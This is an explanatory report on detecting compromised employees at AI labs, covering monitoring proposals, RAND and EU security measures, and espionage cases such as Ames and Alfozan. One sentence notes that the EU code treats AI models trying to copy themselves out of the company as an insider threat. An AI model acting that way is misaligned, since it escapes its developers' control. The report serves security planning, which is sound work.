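# Insider threat detection in AI research labs: changes in work, changes in finances, and the limits of monitoring

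## Insiders in AI labs and the proposal to watch for them

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. The term covers employees and contractors, including a cleaner who can see what a researcher wrote on a whiteboard. Most insiders never harm the organisation. Insider threat detection is the attempt to notice the few who do or are about to. Companies that develop advanced AI models have particular reason to attempt it because some of their staff work with files that are expensive to make but easy to copy.

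A compromised employee is an insider who serves an outside party or a private interest against the employer. An insider risk programme is the set of people, rules and tools an organisation uses to try to prevent, notice and handle the harm such a person can do. Advice to these programmes often names two signs: a drop in the quality of someone's work and a sudden change in their finances. In *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Madhav Malhotra told AI labs to monitor staff for similar signs, including money problems, late or poor work, and sudden wealth. It is far from clear whether a lab can do this lawfully and without accusing many innocent people.

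### How an insider becomes a danger

Most people think first of insiders who are paid for information. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022, gave the Saudi government private data about its critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Wall Street Journal mentioned his case in an October 2026 article on espionage at AI companies, which Mint republished.

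Loyalty to another country or to a cause can produce the same result without payment. In an AI lab, the cause may well be AI itself. Some staff at large labs will always disagree with company policy, such as whether to release models openly, and a commenter on Malhotra's post thought that this alone raised the underlying risk. Several Trump administration officials describe the employment of Chinese nationals as a security vulnerability. But much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, so a lab that treated nationality as a warning sign would flag a large part of its own research staff.

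Coercion can work on people who are not motivated by money or ideology. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect AI models from theft lists extortion alongside bribery and the planting of job candidates, and cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. Disgruntled employees can become a threat without any outside party. RAND puts them in the same class of attacker as well-known criminal hacking groups because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

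Another kind of insider is the engineer who takes files to the next job. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims of this kind, and Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. If such claims are true, the reward may be only a better salary.

Finally, insiders can cause harm through carelessness, without any disloyalty. Malhotra, citing Verizon's 2022 breach statistics, notes that employee error causes more insider incidents than malice does. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on lab security, describes two examples at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured content system revealed the company's Mythos Preview model before it meant to announce it, and later that month the source code of its programming tool Claude Code became public by mistake.

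Bribery, loyalty and coercion leave different traces. A bribe may show up in an employee's finances. An employee who acts out of loyalty receives no money, and their work may not change. A coerced employee may be visibly distressed or may hide it well. Debt can exist before anyone makes an offer, and it could make a person easier to bribe. So even perfect monitoring of finances and performance would miss some compromised employees.

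Monitoring would also have trouble telling a malicious employee from an intruder using that employee's account, because the two can look the same in an access log. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express that November.

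### What there is to steal

The most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights pays only for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also avoids any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to its customers.

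Frontier models' weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a copy that large is hard to move unnoticed. The model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training starts, is far less information. It can leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it, and no log will record it. More people also need to know the architecture.

Training code and unpublished results fall in between. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's messiness may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain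 the weights.

Randy Watt, who runs a consultancy that assesses corporate security, told the Journal that intruders may be after strategic information, or private secrets they can use to blackmail someone else. Stealing one kind of information can make it easier to steal another.

### The proposal and where it comes from

Malhotra addressed his post to chip makers and AI regulators as well as labs. His list of things to monitor in individual staff also includes personal stress, dissatisfaction, bragging, odd office hours and signs of substance abuse. Each item is a risk indicator, an observable fact that people believe is more common among compromised employees than among others, but none proves that an employee is compromised.

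Malhotra credits his recommendations to a 2022 literature review by Marigold Black and colleagues at RAND, which covered insider threats and white-collar crime in non-government organisations generally. The list is not based on data from AI labs, though he wrote that he still hoped to interview their security staff. He also warned that companies seldom report insider incidents because they fear damage to their reputation, so the known cases are probably a skewed sample. He gives no figure for how often any of these signs appears among innocent employees, which is needed to judge how strongly a sign indicates a threat.

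The body of the post describes a milder form of monitoring than its summary does, closer to colleagues looking out for each other. Staff check in about money, relationships, health and changes in their work, and a report about a colleague should usually lead to help. Catching a malicious insider should be a rare side effect. Malhotra says that extreme monitoring programmes reduce privacy, trust and wellbeing.

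Malhotra also suggests joining personnel records to computer logs, so that a researcher with poor recent performance would attract closer scrutiny of the files they open. A system might give employees a trustworthiness score and temporarily withdraw access to certain documents after logins at suspicious times. The security team would then use a performance review, which a manager wrote to help someone improve, to decide how closely to read that person's logs.

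Sudden wealth is an odd warning sign to look for in the AI industry, because employees can acquire it legitimately by selling shares. OpenAI reportedly let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that 600 people sold shares for a total of $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each.

### What labs are known to do

The public evidence on what the labs themselves do is mostly about staff training. OpenAI has warned employees that competitors and state-sponsored actors may offer them money, listen in on them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to people familiar with the sessions who spoke to the Journal for its article in Mint. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. OpenAI also tells staff to leave clothing with the company logo at the office,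 to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders.

All of this teaches people to notice when somebody is trying to manipulate them, but doesn't involve monitoring their bank balances or output. OpenAI's spokesperson added only that the company has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security, without saying what the team monitors. A lab has good reason to keep its detection rules secret, so the lack of public detail is weak evidence about whether it monitors employees' finances or work.

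Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that the usual approach is to verify who a person is and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound, because a check at hiring cannot reveal a bribe offered three years later.

The Journal's article followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, who was charged on 13 October 2026 over a hidden recording device in a conference room. Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. In the November article in The Indian Express, the five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Will DePue, a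 researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI answered that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It has restricted access to sensitive work and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. Most of the critics are anonymous and some have left the company, so their claims should be treated with caution. But OpenAI did not deny that the shared repository existed. Its reply was about how much the repository contained.

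The complaints matter to the monitoring proposal because they are about access. An engineer who cannot open a project cannot sell its code, whatever their finances. A lab that leaves its code open to thousands of people is relying on its detection programme to make up for weak access controls.

### What outside bodies ask for

RAND's study defined five security levels by the attackers that a lab at each level could probably stop. It first includes insiders at Security Level 3. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers acting on opportunity, and RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model but concedes that they are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

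A Level 3 lab runs background checks on all employees and puts those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems through "extensive screening every six months". RAND refers to guides from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Insider Threat Task Force for the details. The lab also trains staff to report suspicious activity. In support of this training, RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. Level 4 adds integrity tests of employees.

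Even so, RAND relies mainly on limiting what a trusted person can do. At Level 3, no more than 20 people may make copies of the model weights, and no more than 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network. Another option lets researchers run their own code on the weights but caps how much data they can take out, for example at one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a thief can compress the weights or take only some of them. Removing a tenth of the model would still take about eight years, and the cap works equally well whether the person is bribed, blackmailed or careless.

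RAND based these 2024 benchmarks on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, and offered them as a rough guide rather than a standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the current security of frontier labs to be "broadly equivalent" to Level 3, but doesn't show how it reached that judgement. This seems to conflict with what Reuters heard about OpenAI's code, because RAND expects labs at Level 1 and above to give each user only the access they need. Both could be true if labs guard their weights much better than their research, as OpenAI's reply implies.

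In Europe the main text is the security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote in a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations. The chapter defines insider threats more broadly than usual, including accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company as well as disgruntled staff and industrial spies.

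Companies that sign the code commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control them. They also commit to training staff to recognise and report insider threats, limiting the number of people with less protected access to the weights, and reviewing authorisations at least every six months. Another commitment is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the code's glossary does not define and which could mean anything from a staged bribe to a fake phishing email. The European Commission calls for monitoring software on all networks and devices to detect suspicious activity. The insider provisions do not mention employees' finances or the quality of their work.

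California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law. It is relevant to insider threats through what developers publish about their own safeguards. A lab looking for a list of personnel measures will find the European code more useful.

A lab that adopts Malhotra's list therefore goes beyond what these texts spell out, and still has most of the work to do. It has to choose which signs to watch for by checking whether people who betrayed their employers showed them beforehand and whether anyone could have noticed. It also has to find out what information the law lets it collect, especially credit reports. It then has to combine weak signs without overwhelming the security team with false alarms, and decide who acts on a warning and how. Throughout, it has to keep the trust of its staff, because it relies on them to report anyone who seems out of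 place.

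## What known cases showed before discovery

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and later to Russia, is the case that best fits the proposal to watch for poor work and sudden wealth. Colleagues noticed and discussed both signs, but he still spied for almost nine years before the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Other known cases fit less well. Some spies did excellent work and took no money. At technology companies, pay can be so high that a bribe would be hard to notice, and access records or room searches more often exposed people there.

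### Aldrich Ames

The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The committee relied heavily on an inquiry by the CIA's inspector general, whose staff interviewed more than 300 people, including Ames. Ames's work was poor for much of his career, but the bad years did not match the years when he was spying.

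Aldrich Ames served the CIA in Ankara until 1972, where his superiors came to think him unsuited to field work and suggested that he might spend the rest of his career at headquarters. He received his best reviews in New York between 1976 and 1981, then weaker ones in Mexico City. In April 1985, 13 years after leaving Ankara, he first approached the Soviets and offered secrets to the KGB. He was back at headquarters by then, and his supervisor rated his performance excellent. His reviews at that point would have suggested that he was recovering from a bad posting.

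Aldrich Ames's work got worse in Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989. One supervisor described his efforts to find new sources as "desultory", and another recalled that he was drunk about three times a week. The drinking could explain the poor work without any spying, and it had started long before Rome. CIA security staff had to help him home after a Christmas party in 1973. His written reviews were also unreliable. In his final post, at the CIA's Counternarcotics Center, his immediate supervisors rated him a strong performer even though they knew he slept at his desk, but the annual reviews that compared officers of his grade put him in the bottom sixth.

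Colleagues in Rome also noticed that he asked about cases outside his job. One subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet embassy official and confirmed it by searching the office database, but she told no senior manager. These observations were better evidence than the poor reviews because they concerned information he didn't need and contacts he was supposed to report.

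Aldrich Ames's money troubles began before his spying. When he separated from his first wife in 1983, he took on $33,350 of debts and agreed to pay her another $12,600 in instalments. He believed the settlement might bankrupt him. He later told Senator Dennis DeConcini that it was "not a truly desperate situation" and that he had overreacted. A check in early 1985 might have found the debts, but it would not have shown how frightened he was, and many people owe money after a divorce.

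Once the KGB began paying him, Ames showed unexplained affluence, meaning spending or assets that a person's known lawful income can't account for. Between April 1985 and November 1993, he spent at least $1,397,300, while his take-home pay from the CIA was $336,164. He bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage and two Jaguars within three years. One colleague in Rome knew of telephone bills of $5,000 a month, and another said everyone there talked about his spending.

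The CIA's security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there. But Ames had let people believe that his second wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, and this seems to have settled the matter. Nothing went into his personnel or security file. The CIA had heard the same story in 1984, before Ames had any wealth to explain, from people it interviewed for a premarital background check, but it had made no financial enquiries in Colombia.

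In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew the couple well told the agency's Counterintelligence Center that Ames had seemed short of money before his posting to Rome and now seemed unusually well off. The employee doubted that the money came from the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, because they were not wealthy. The employee also knew that Ames had had access to a group of Soviet operations that the CIA lost in 1985 and 1986, when the KGB arrested one source after another.

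An investigator looked into the tip and found no mortgage on the house. In January 1990 the Treasury Department supplied records of three large currency transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, the CIA assigned him other leads it considered more urgent. The tip was right, but the arrest came more than four years after it.

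The same investigator had already spent about a year on a very similar tip. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that an officer in the Soviet division was spending far more than a CIA salary could explain. The officer had access to some of the lost operations and had a history of difficult polygraph (lie-detector) examinations. The investigator confirmed the spending. Although the officer proved that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, the CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations.

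Within two years, the CIA received tips about two people who had access to lost operations and lived far beyond their pay. A spouse's family money seemed to explain the spending in both cases, and in one it did. Spending alone could not distinguish the spy from the innocent colleague, and investigating the colleague used up the time of the only investigator assigned to the losses. During the same period, he also reviewed 90 employees of one CIA office for a possible KGB agent, narrowed them to ten suspects, and reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out.

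Ames also passed a routine polygraph examination that the CIA gave him in May 1986, a year after he began spying. He reacted to a question about approaches from foreign intelligence services and explained that his job made him sensitive to the subject. When FBI specialists studied the charts in 1993, they concluded that the examiner had never resolved the reaction. Ames later said that he might not have started spying if he had known the test was coming.

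The committee concluded that Ames's sudden affluence finally made him the focus of the investigation, but the affluence became useful only once investigators could compare it with other evidence. They had known about the lost operations since 1985, and only a limited group of people had access to them. In 1992, investigators compared the dates of Ames's bank deposits with those of his known meetings with a Soviet official and found that they matched. The FBI saw the pattern again in November 1993, when about $43,200 reached his accounts in the days after a trip to Bogotá.

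The CIA knew it had a problem because its sources were disappearing, but a lab may never get such a warning. If somebody copies its model weights or code, the lab still has the originals, so it may have no loss to investigate and no reason to look at anyone's bank deposits.

### Spies who were not paid

Changes in work or finances would not have exposed Ana Montes, a leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who passed secrets to Cuba from the mid-1980s. Her superiors thought highly of her. She spied because she objected to American policy in Latin America, not for money, so there was no sudden wealth to find.

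In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about Montes based on little more than instinct. A security official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he dropped the matter. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he remembered her. FBI agents arrested her in September 2001. As with Ames, a colleague's report came years before the arrest and became useful when investigators could connect it to other evidence. In Montes's case, though, nobody could have confirmed the report by looking at her bank account or performance reviews.

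Family money can provide an innocent explanation for someone's finances, but it can also hide a motive. In October 2024, CIA analyst Asif Rahman leaked secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. He pleaded guilty the following January. At an earlier detention hearing, prosecutor Troy Edwards argued that Rahman's motive appeared to be ideological, because he had access to a multimillion-dollar family trust and no financial incentive (Israel National News, *Judge rules*, 2024).

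Edwards reasoned by elimination, which is a weak method because rich people can want more money. Still, a programme that watched for debt would have ranked Rahman among the lowest-risk people it monitored. It would rank most senior researchers at a frontier lab the same way.

### Bribes, outside jobs and share sales

The clearest case of payment at a technology company is that of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa. A jury convicted him in 2022. According to the indictment, as Courthouse News described it in *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*, a Saudi official gave him a watch worth at least $20,000 in December 2014. Two months later the official put $100,000 into a relative's bank account in Lebanon. More payments followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

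Twitter had little chance of seeing most of this, because the account was in another country and in another person's name, and an employer cannot monitor the finances of someone who has left. A colleague might have recognised the watch, however. Twitter's policy required the employee to report such gifts, and prosecutors said he did not. With such a rule, an employer can ask whether someone declared a gift, which is easier to answer than whether they look too rich.

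The FBI alleged that agents came to Abouammo's home to ask about the $100,000 payment and that he hurriedly produced a false consulting contract to explain it, according to The Seattle Times article *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*. By then he had left Twitter and moved to Seattle.

Twitter itself came to suspect another employee, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah, of opening users' accounts without authorisation. In December 2015 its managers confronted him and placed him on leave. He left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. Prosecutors allege that he looked at the private data of more than 6,000 users. The managers did not need to know whether anyone was paying him, because the access records were enough to justify confronting him.

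While working as a software engineer at Google, Linwei Ding pursued two roles at companies in China that Google did not know about. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. A Justice Department announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* (2025), alleged that he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young company around June 2022. It also alleged that by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company and was acting as its chief executive.

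Prosecutors dated his copying of Google files to almost exactly the same twelve months, from May 2022 to May 2023. An employee with two undisclosed jobs might well do less work at the first, but the published allegations describe a conflict of interest, not his performance at Google. Google could have asked staff to declare outside work, and company registers or investor events might have contradicted a false answer. This check is narrower than reading someone's bank statements and closer to what an employer has a right to know.

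xAI's lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li concerns money that he received openly. The company alleges that in the summer of 2025 Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and took confidential files before resigning. These are one side's claims in a civil suit. Even if they are correct, the share sale was a poor warning. Employees sell shares to buy houses, pay taxes or spread their risk, and some of them also plan to leave. A large sale shortly before a resignation may be a reason to check that departing staff have returned everything. It is not much of a reason to suspect theft.

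### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Prosecutors charged OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 over a recording device in a conference room. He faces charges of intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has convicted him of anything. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was "no spy story" before the court.

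The week before the hearing, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But at the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel reported both statements in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. It said his trial was set for 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

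His career showed no obvious warning signs. The Los Angeles Times, in *Here's what we know about the man*, described him as an accomplished engineer with degrees from MIT and Berkeley and five years at Meta. The article mentions no complaints about his work at OpenAI, where he had been on the product team since July 2025.

His finances did not look strained either. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined, according to CBS News in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly messaged him, urging him to return and join a Saudi AI project, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. By this account, his reward would have been a future position, and the largest sum involved came from OpenAI. The Khaleej Times article *US judge orders engineer held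 without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

The spending that gave Ames away, including a new Jaguar and a house without a mortgage, was remarkable at the CIA in 1989 but would barely stand out among people paid on this scale. He spent about $1.06 million more than his take-home pay over eight and a half years. Even adjusted for inflation, that is a fraction of the reported $11 million average from OpenAI's 2025 share sale.

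OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September when it searched the room. The search was a routine check, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays the Financial Times. The company then identified a suspect with the help of its own AI tools. Prosecutors say that cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that a camera installed afterwards showed him checking behind the television.

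Prosecutors say he installed the device on 28 September, two days before the team's search found it. They also say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks that month. If both allegations are right, the search stopped the recording but came too late to prevent most of it.

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan repeatedly used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to look for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. OpenAI could have seen this activity on its own systems. It resembles the curiosity that colleagues noticed in Ames in Rome. But Alfozan was well known in circles linking Silicon Valley and Saudi technology, and had hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended, so he might have been curious about such meetings for ordinary reasons. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions,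 and one of them argued in court that he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, as The Straits Times reported in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

Alfozan's travel plans are similarly ambiguous. He had arranged two months of parental leave and booked one-way flights to Riyadh for himself, his wife and their baby. Prosecutors see this as preparation to flee. His lawyer said the trip was already booked and that Alfozan had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November. Colleagues could have known about the leave beforehand, but a new father's visit to his home country is weak grounds for reporting him to security.

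Alfozan's nationality was public, and he had said on a podcast that he wanted to work in Saudi Arabia again one day, but neither fact is evidence of a crime. His lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that his client's birthplace had attracted the most attention (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026). A lab that responds to this case by watching its foreign staff would be drawing the wrong lesson. The device was found because somebody checked a sensitive room, and such checks work regardless of who planted the device.

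### The cases side by side

| Person and legal status | Work before discovery | Money | Who noticed, and what led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA; pleaded guilty in 1994 | Uneven for decades; excellent reviews when he began spying, poor work in Rome later | Debts beforehand, then spending of about four times his take-home pay | A colleague reported his wealth in 1989; investigators later matched deposits to meetings |
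| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency; pleaded guilty in 2002 | Highly regarded | No sudden wealth; she spied from conviction | A colleague reported a suspicion in 1996; an FBI search for a Cuban agent gave it meaning in 2000 |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter; convicted in 2022 | No complaint reported | An expensive watch, money in a relative's account abroad, payments after he left | FBI agents asked about a $100,000 payment after he had left |
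| Linwei Ding, Google; convicted in January 2026 | No decline described in the charges | Roles at two companies in China | Google investigated his file transfers and learned of his outside role |
| Xuechen Li, xAI; civil allegations | No decline alleged as a warning sign | Allegedly sold about $7 million of shares before leaving | xAI accused him after he resigned |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI; charged in October 2026, pleaded not guilty | Accomplished career; no complaint reported | $385,000 salary and $2.2 million equity grant; alleged offer of a future role | The security team found a device in a routine check, then identified a suspect |

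Ames is the only person in the table who showed both signs, and his work declined after he had begun spying. Colleagues helped build the cases against Ames and Montes, while the technology companies relied more on technical records and physical checks. Six cases are far too few to estimate how often any sign appears.

### Motive and payment in 209 cases

A larger collection covers espionage against the United States. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) uses public sources to examine 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, divided into three cohorts by when they began. Herbig wrote it for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US military research body.

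Money was a motive for 41 percent of those who started between 1947 and 1979, 45 percent of those who started in the 1980s, and 28 percent of the 67 people who started in 1990 or later. Money was still the most common motive in this last group, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. Resentment against the employer and a wish to please somebody were less common.

The payment figures give even less reason to expect that financial monitoring will find spies. In the recent cohort, 68 percent received no payment. Authorities intercepted a quarter of the cohort before they could pass any information, which explains some of the unpaid cases but not all of them. Three-quarters of the cohort passed information and only 32 percent received any payment, so at least 43 percent passed information without being paid.

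The shift may come partly from a change in whom the authorities treat as spies. In the 1980s cohort, 95 percent had committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing protected national security information to a foreign government. In the recent cohort the share fell to 78 percent, as prosecutors increasingly treated leaks, breaches of export law and other offences in a similar way. People who leak to the press seldom do it for payment, so counting them would raise the unpaid share. Their cases are still relevant to an AI lab, because an employee might publish its secrets on principle.

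The figures cover only people whom the authorities caught and whose cases became public. It is hard to tell which way this distorts them. Large unexplained deposits may help investigators catch paid spies, which would overstate how common payment is. Undercover agents may also catch clumsy volunteers before anyone pays them, which would understate it. Most of the 209 worked for the government or the armed forces, where salaries are modest and many jobs require a security clearance. The collection includes no innocent colleagues for comparison, so it cannot show how many of them also had debts, a new house or a bad year at work.

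In the recent cohort, 60 percent volunteered and 40 percent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services brought in 60 percent of those recruited, and family or friends brought in the rest. So only about a quarter of the cohort began with an approach from a foreign service, which is the situation OpenAI prepares its staff for with its story about the spy in the playground. Most of the others made the first approach themselves, often by contacting an embassy.

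## Noticing a change in someone's work

Compromised employees, whether they volunteered or were recruited, usually keep doing their ordinary jobs, so their work is most of what the employer can see. Managers see how much they produce and how good it is, colleagues see how they behave, and computer logs record what they open, copy and search for. Lists of warning signs tend to mix these together, although some are much better evidence of a possible theft than others.

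### Output, conduct and use of systems

Output means the quality and timeliness of the work. It falls when, for example, someone's code keeps failing its tests or their experiment finishes two weeks late. A fall in output has little connection with theft, because copying a file takes minutes and does not make anyone's code worse. A spy who wants to keep their access also has good reason to work well, as Ana Montes did.

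Changes in conduct include missed meetings, conflict and withdrawal from colleagues. These mostly concern wellbeing, but they matter more where a lab fears sabotage, because someone who is furious with their employer may want to damage it. A few kinds of conduct bear directly on security, such as ignoring security procedures or hiding contacts that must be reported, because they break rules regardless of the person's mood.

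How someone uses the lab's systems is the part of their work most closely linked to compromise, because most of what a lab wants to protect is on its computers. The amount of activity matters less than whether the job calls for it. An engineer who works on voice products may have a good reason to open the design of an unreleased training method, and somebody can ask what the reason is. At Twitter, managers confronted Ali Alzabarah on the basis of access records alone.

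A manager can respond to late work by asking how the person is doing. A security analyst needs the access records but rarely needs to know about missed meetings.

### Does work get worse before an insider acts?

The belief that a change in someone's work can warn of an insider threat owes much to studies by the US Secret Service and the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which examined incidents that had already been discovered. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, reports that in many insider crimes managers and co-workers had noticed stress, disgruntlement or other problems in the offender, but nobody raised an alarm. Some did not recognise the signs, and others never recorded them. RAND cites a similar finding by the Defense Department.

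This kind of evidence has two weaknesses. After an arrest, colleagues search their memories for odd behavior, and they could find some for most people. The case studies, like Herbig's collection of spies, also include no innocent colleagues for comparison. If a third of offenders had a bad year at work beforehand, and a third of their innocent colleagues did too, an investigator could not use a bad year to tell the two groups apart.

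PNNL's researchers built a Bayesian belief network, a model of linked probabilities in which each observed workplace sign raises or lowers the estimated risk. Staff with experience of personnel problems helped design it. The researchers then asked human resources and management professionals to rate the risk in sample scenarios, and the professionals' ratings agreed strongly with the model's. So the model reproduces what experienced people believe about risky employees, but the experiment did not test whether those beliefs are correct, because the scenarios had no real outcomes.

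The psychologist Frank Greitzer worked on a later study of this kind, *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, which found that experts gave some indicators more weight than others. A lab that simply counted how many indicators an employee showed would therefore depart from expert opinion, and it would also lack evidence from outcomes to support its method.

In a seminar talk, Greitzer (2022) presented the "critical pathway", an account of how insider incidents develop, which he credits to Shaw and Sellers. It begins with personal predispositions, such as earlier violations, and adds stressors such as job insecurity, financial stress or substance abuse. Concerning behaviours follow, including performance issues, disgruntlement and disregard for security procedures. The employer may then make things worse by overreacting. Greitzer's diagram also includes counselling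 and employee assistance.

If this account is right, an employer can still help someone when their work starts to decline. A decline in work is less useful for prediction, because many people do worse work in a stressful year without going further along the pathway. Greitzer's diagram ends in sabotage, for which a grievance is a plausible motive. Someone who sells model weights needn't be unhappy at work, so the case for watching output is even weaker for that kind of insider.

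Current advice often overlooks this gap. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), a paper from an association that serves the US intelligence community and its contractors, lists productivity dips, changes of tone and shifts in access as early signs that AI could flag. It calls disengagement a frequent precursor to "turnover or sabotage", but these are very different outcomes, and most disengaged employees who do anything about it find another job. The paper warns against treating every disengaged employee as a threat, but it also says every pattern of disengagement should be assessed for risk. Several of its references are pages by companies that sell security software.

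### Ordinary reasons for a change

Most changes in someone's work have ordinary causes. Illness, grief and a new baby all reduce output. So does working on a harder problem, which may be what the lab hired the person to do. Some of the best engineers appear to produce less as they become senior, because they spend their time reviewing other people's code.

| What the employer notices | Common innocent explanations | What would make it a security question |
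|---|---|---|
| Less finished work, or late work | Illness, caring for a relative, burnout, a harder project, time spent training others | An undeclared job elsewhere |
| Missed meetings, withdrawal or quarrels | Grief, depression, a dispute with a manager, a plan to leave | A threat to damage systems, or contacts hidden in breach of a rule |
| Work at unusual hours | Childcare, insomnia, colleagues in another time zone, an overnight training run | Access at those hours to material unrelated to the job |
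| Large copies of data | A backup, a new experiment, a move between computing clusters | A destination that the lab does not control |
| Searches outside the person's project | Curiosity, reuse of code, a planned transfer | Repeated access to sensitive material that the person can't explain |

The entries in the last column all concern a rule or an asset. A lab can look for them directly without waiting for someone's work to get worse.

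### Measuring a change against a baseline

A lab that still wants to measure changes in output needs a baseline, the person's or team's usual pattern of activity. Comparing everyone with a company average would flag slow, careful people every week. The usual way to compare someone with their own past is a z-score:

z = (current value − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the figure normally varies from week to week. Suppose an engineer completes an average of 12 reviewed code changes a week, with a standard deviation of 3. This week she completes 5. Her z-score is (5 − 12) / 3, or about −2.3, so she is about 2.3 standard deviations below her average. If her weekly totals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one week in a hundred would be this low by chance alone.

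Now suppose that her colleagues also had a bad week, and the team's median score was −2.1. Her score of −2.3 is only 0.2 below that. Perhaps the review system was down for two days, or the whole team was finishing a paper. Whatever the cause, it wasn't particular to her, so her score is no longer suspicious. If her colleagues had had a normal week, her manager would have a reason to ask whether she was all right.

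The formula is easy to misapply. A few weeks of data give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and including a two-week holiday in the baseline makes normal variation look larger than it is. If the lab keeps updating the baseline, a slow decline becomes part of it. If the lab doesn't update it, an engineer who moves into management will look alarming for months. Anyone who learns that the lab counts code changes can inflate their count by splitting each change in two.

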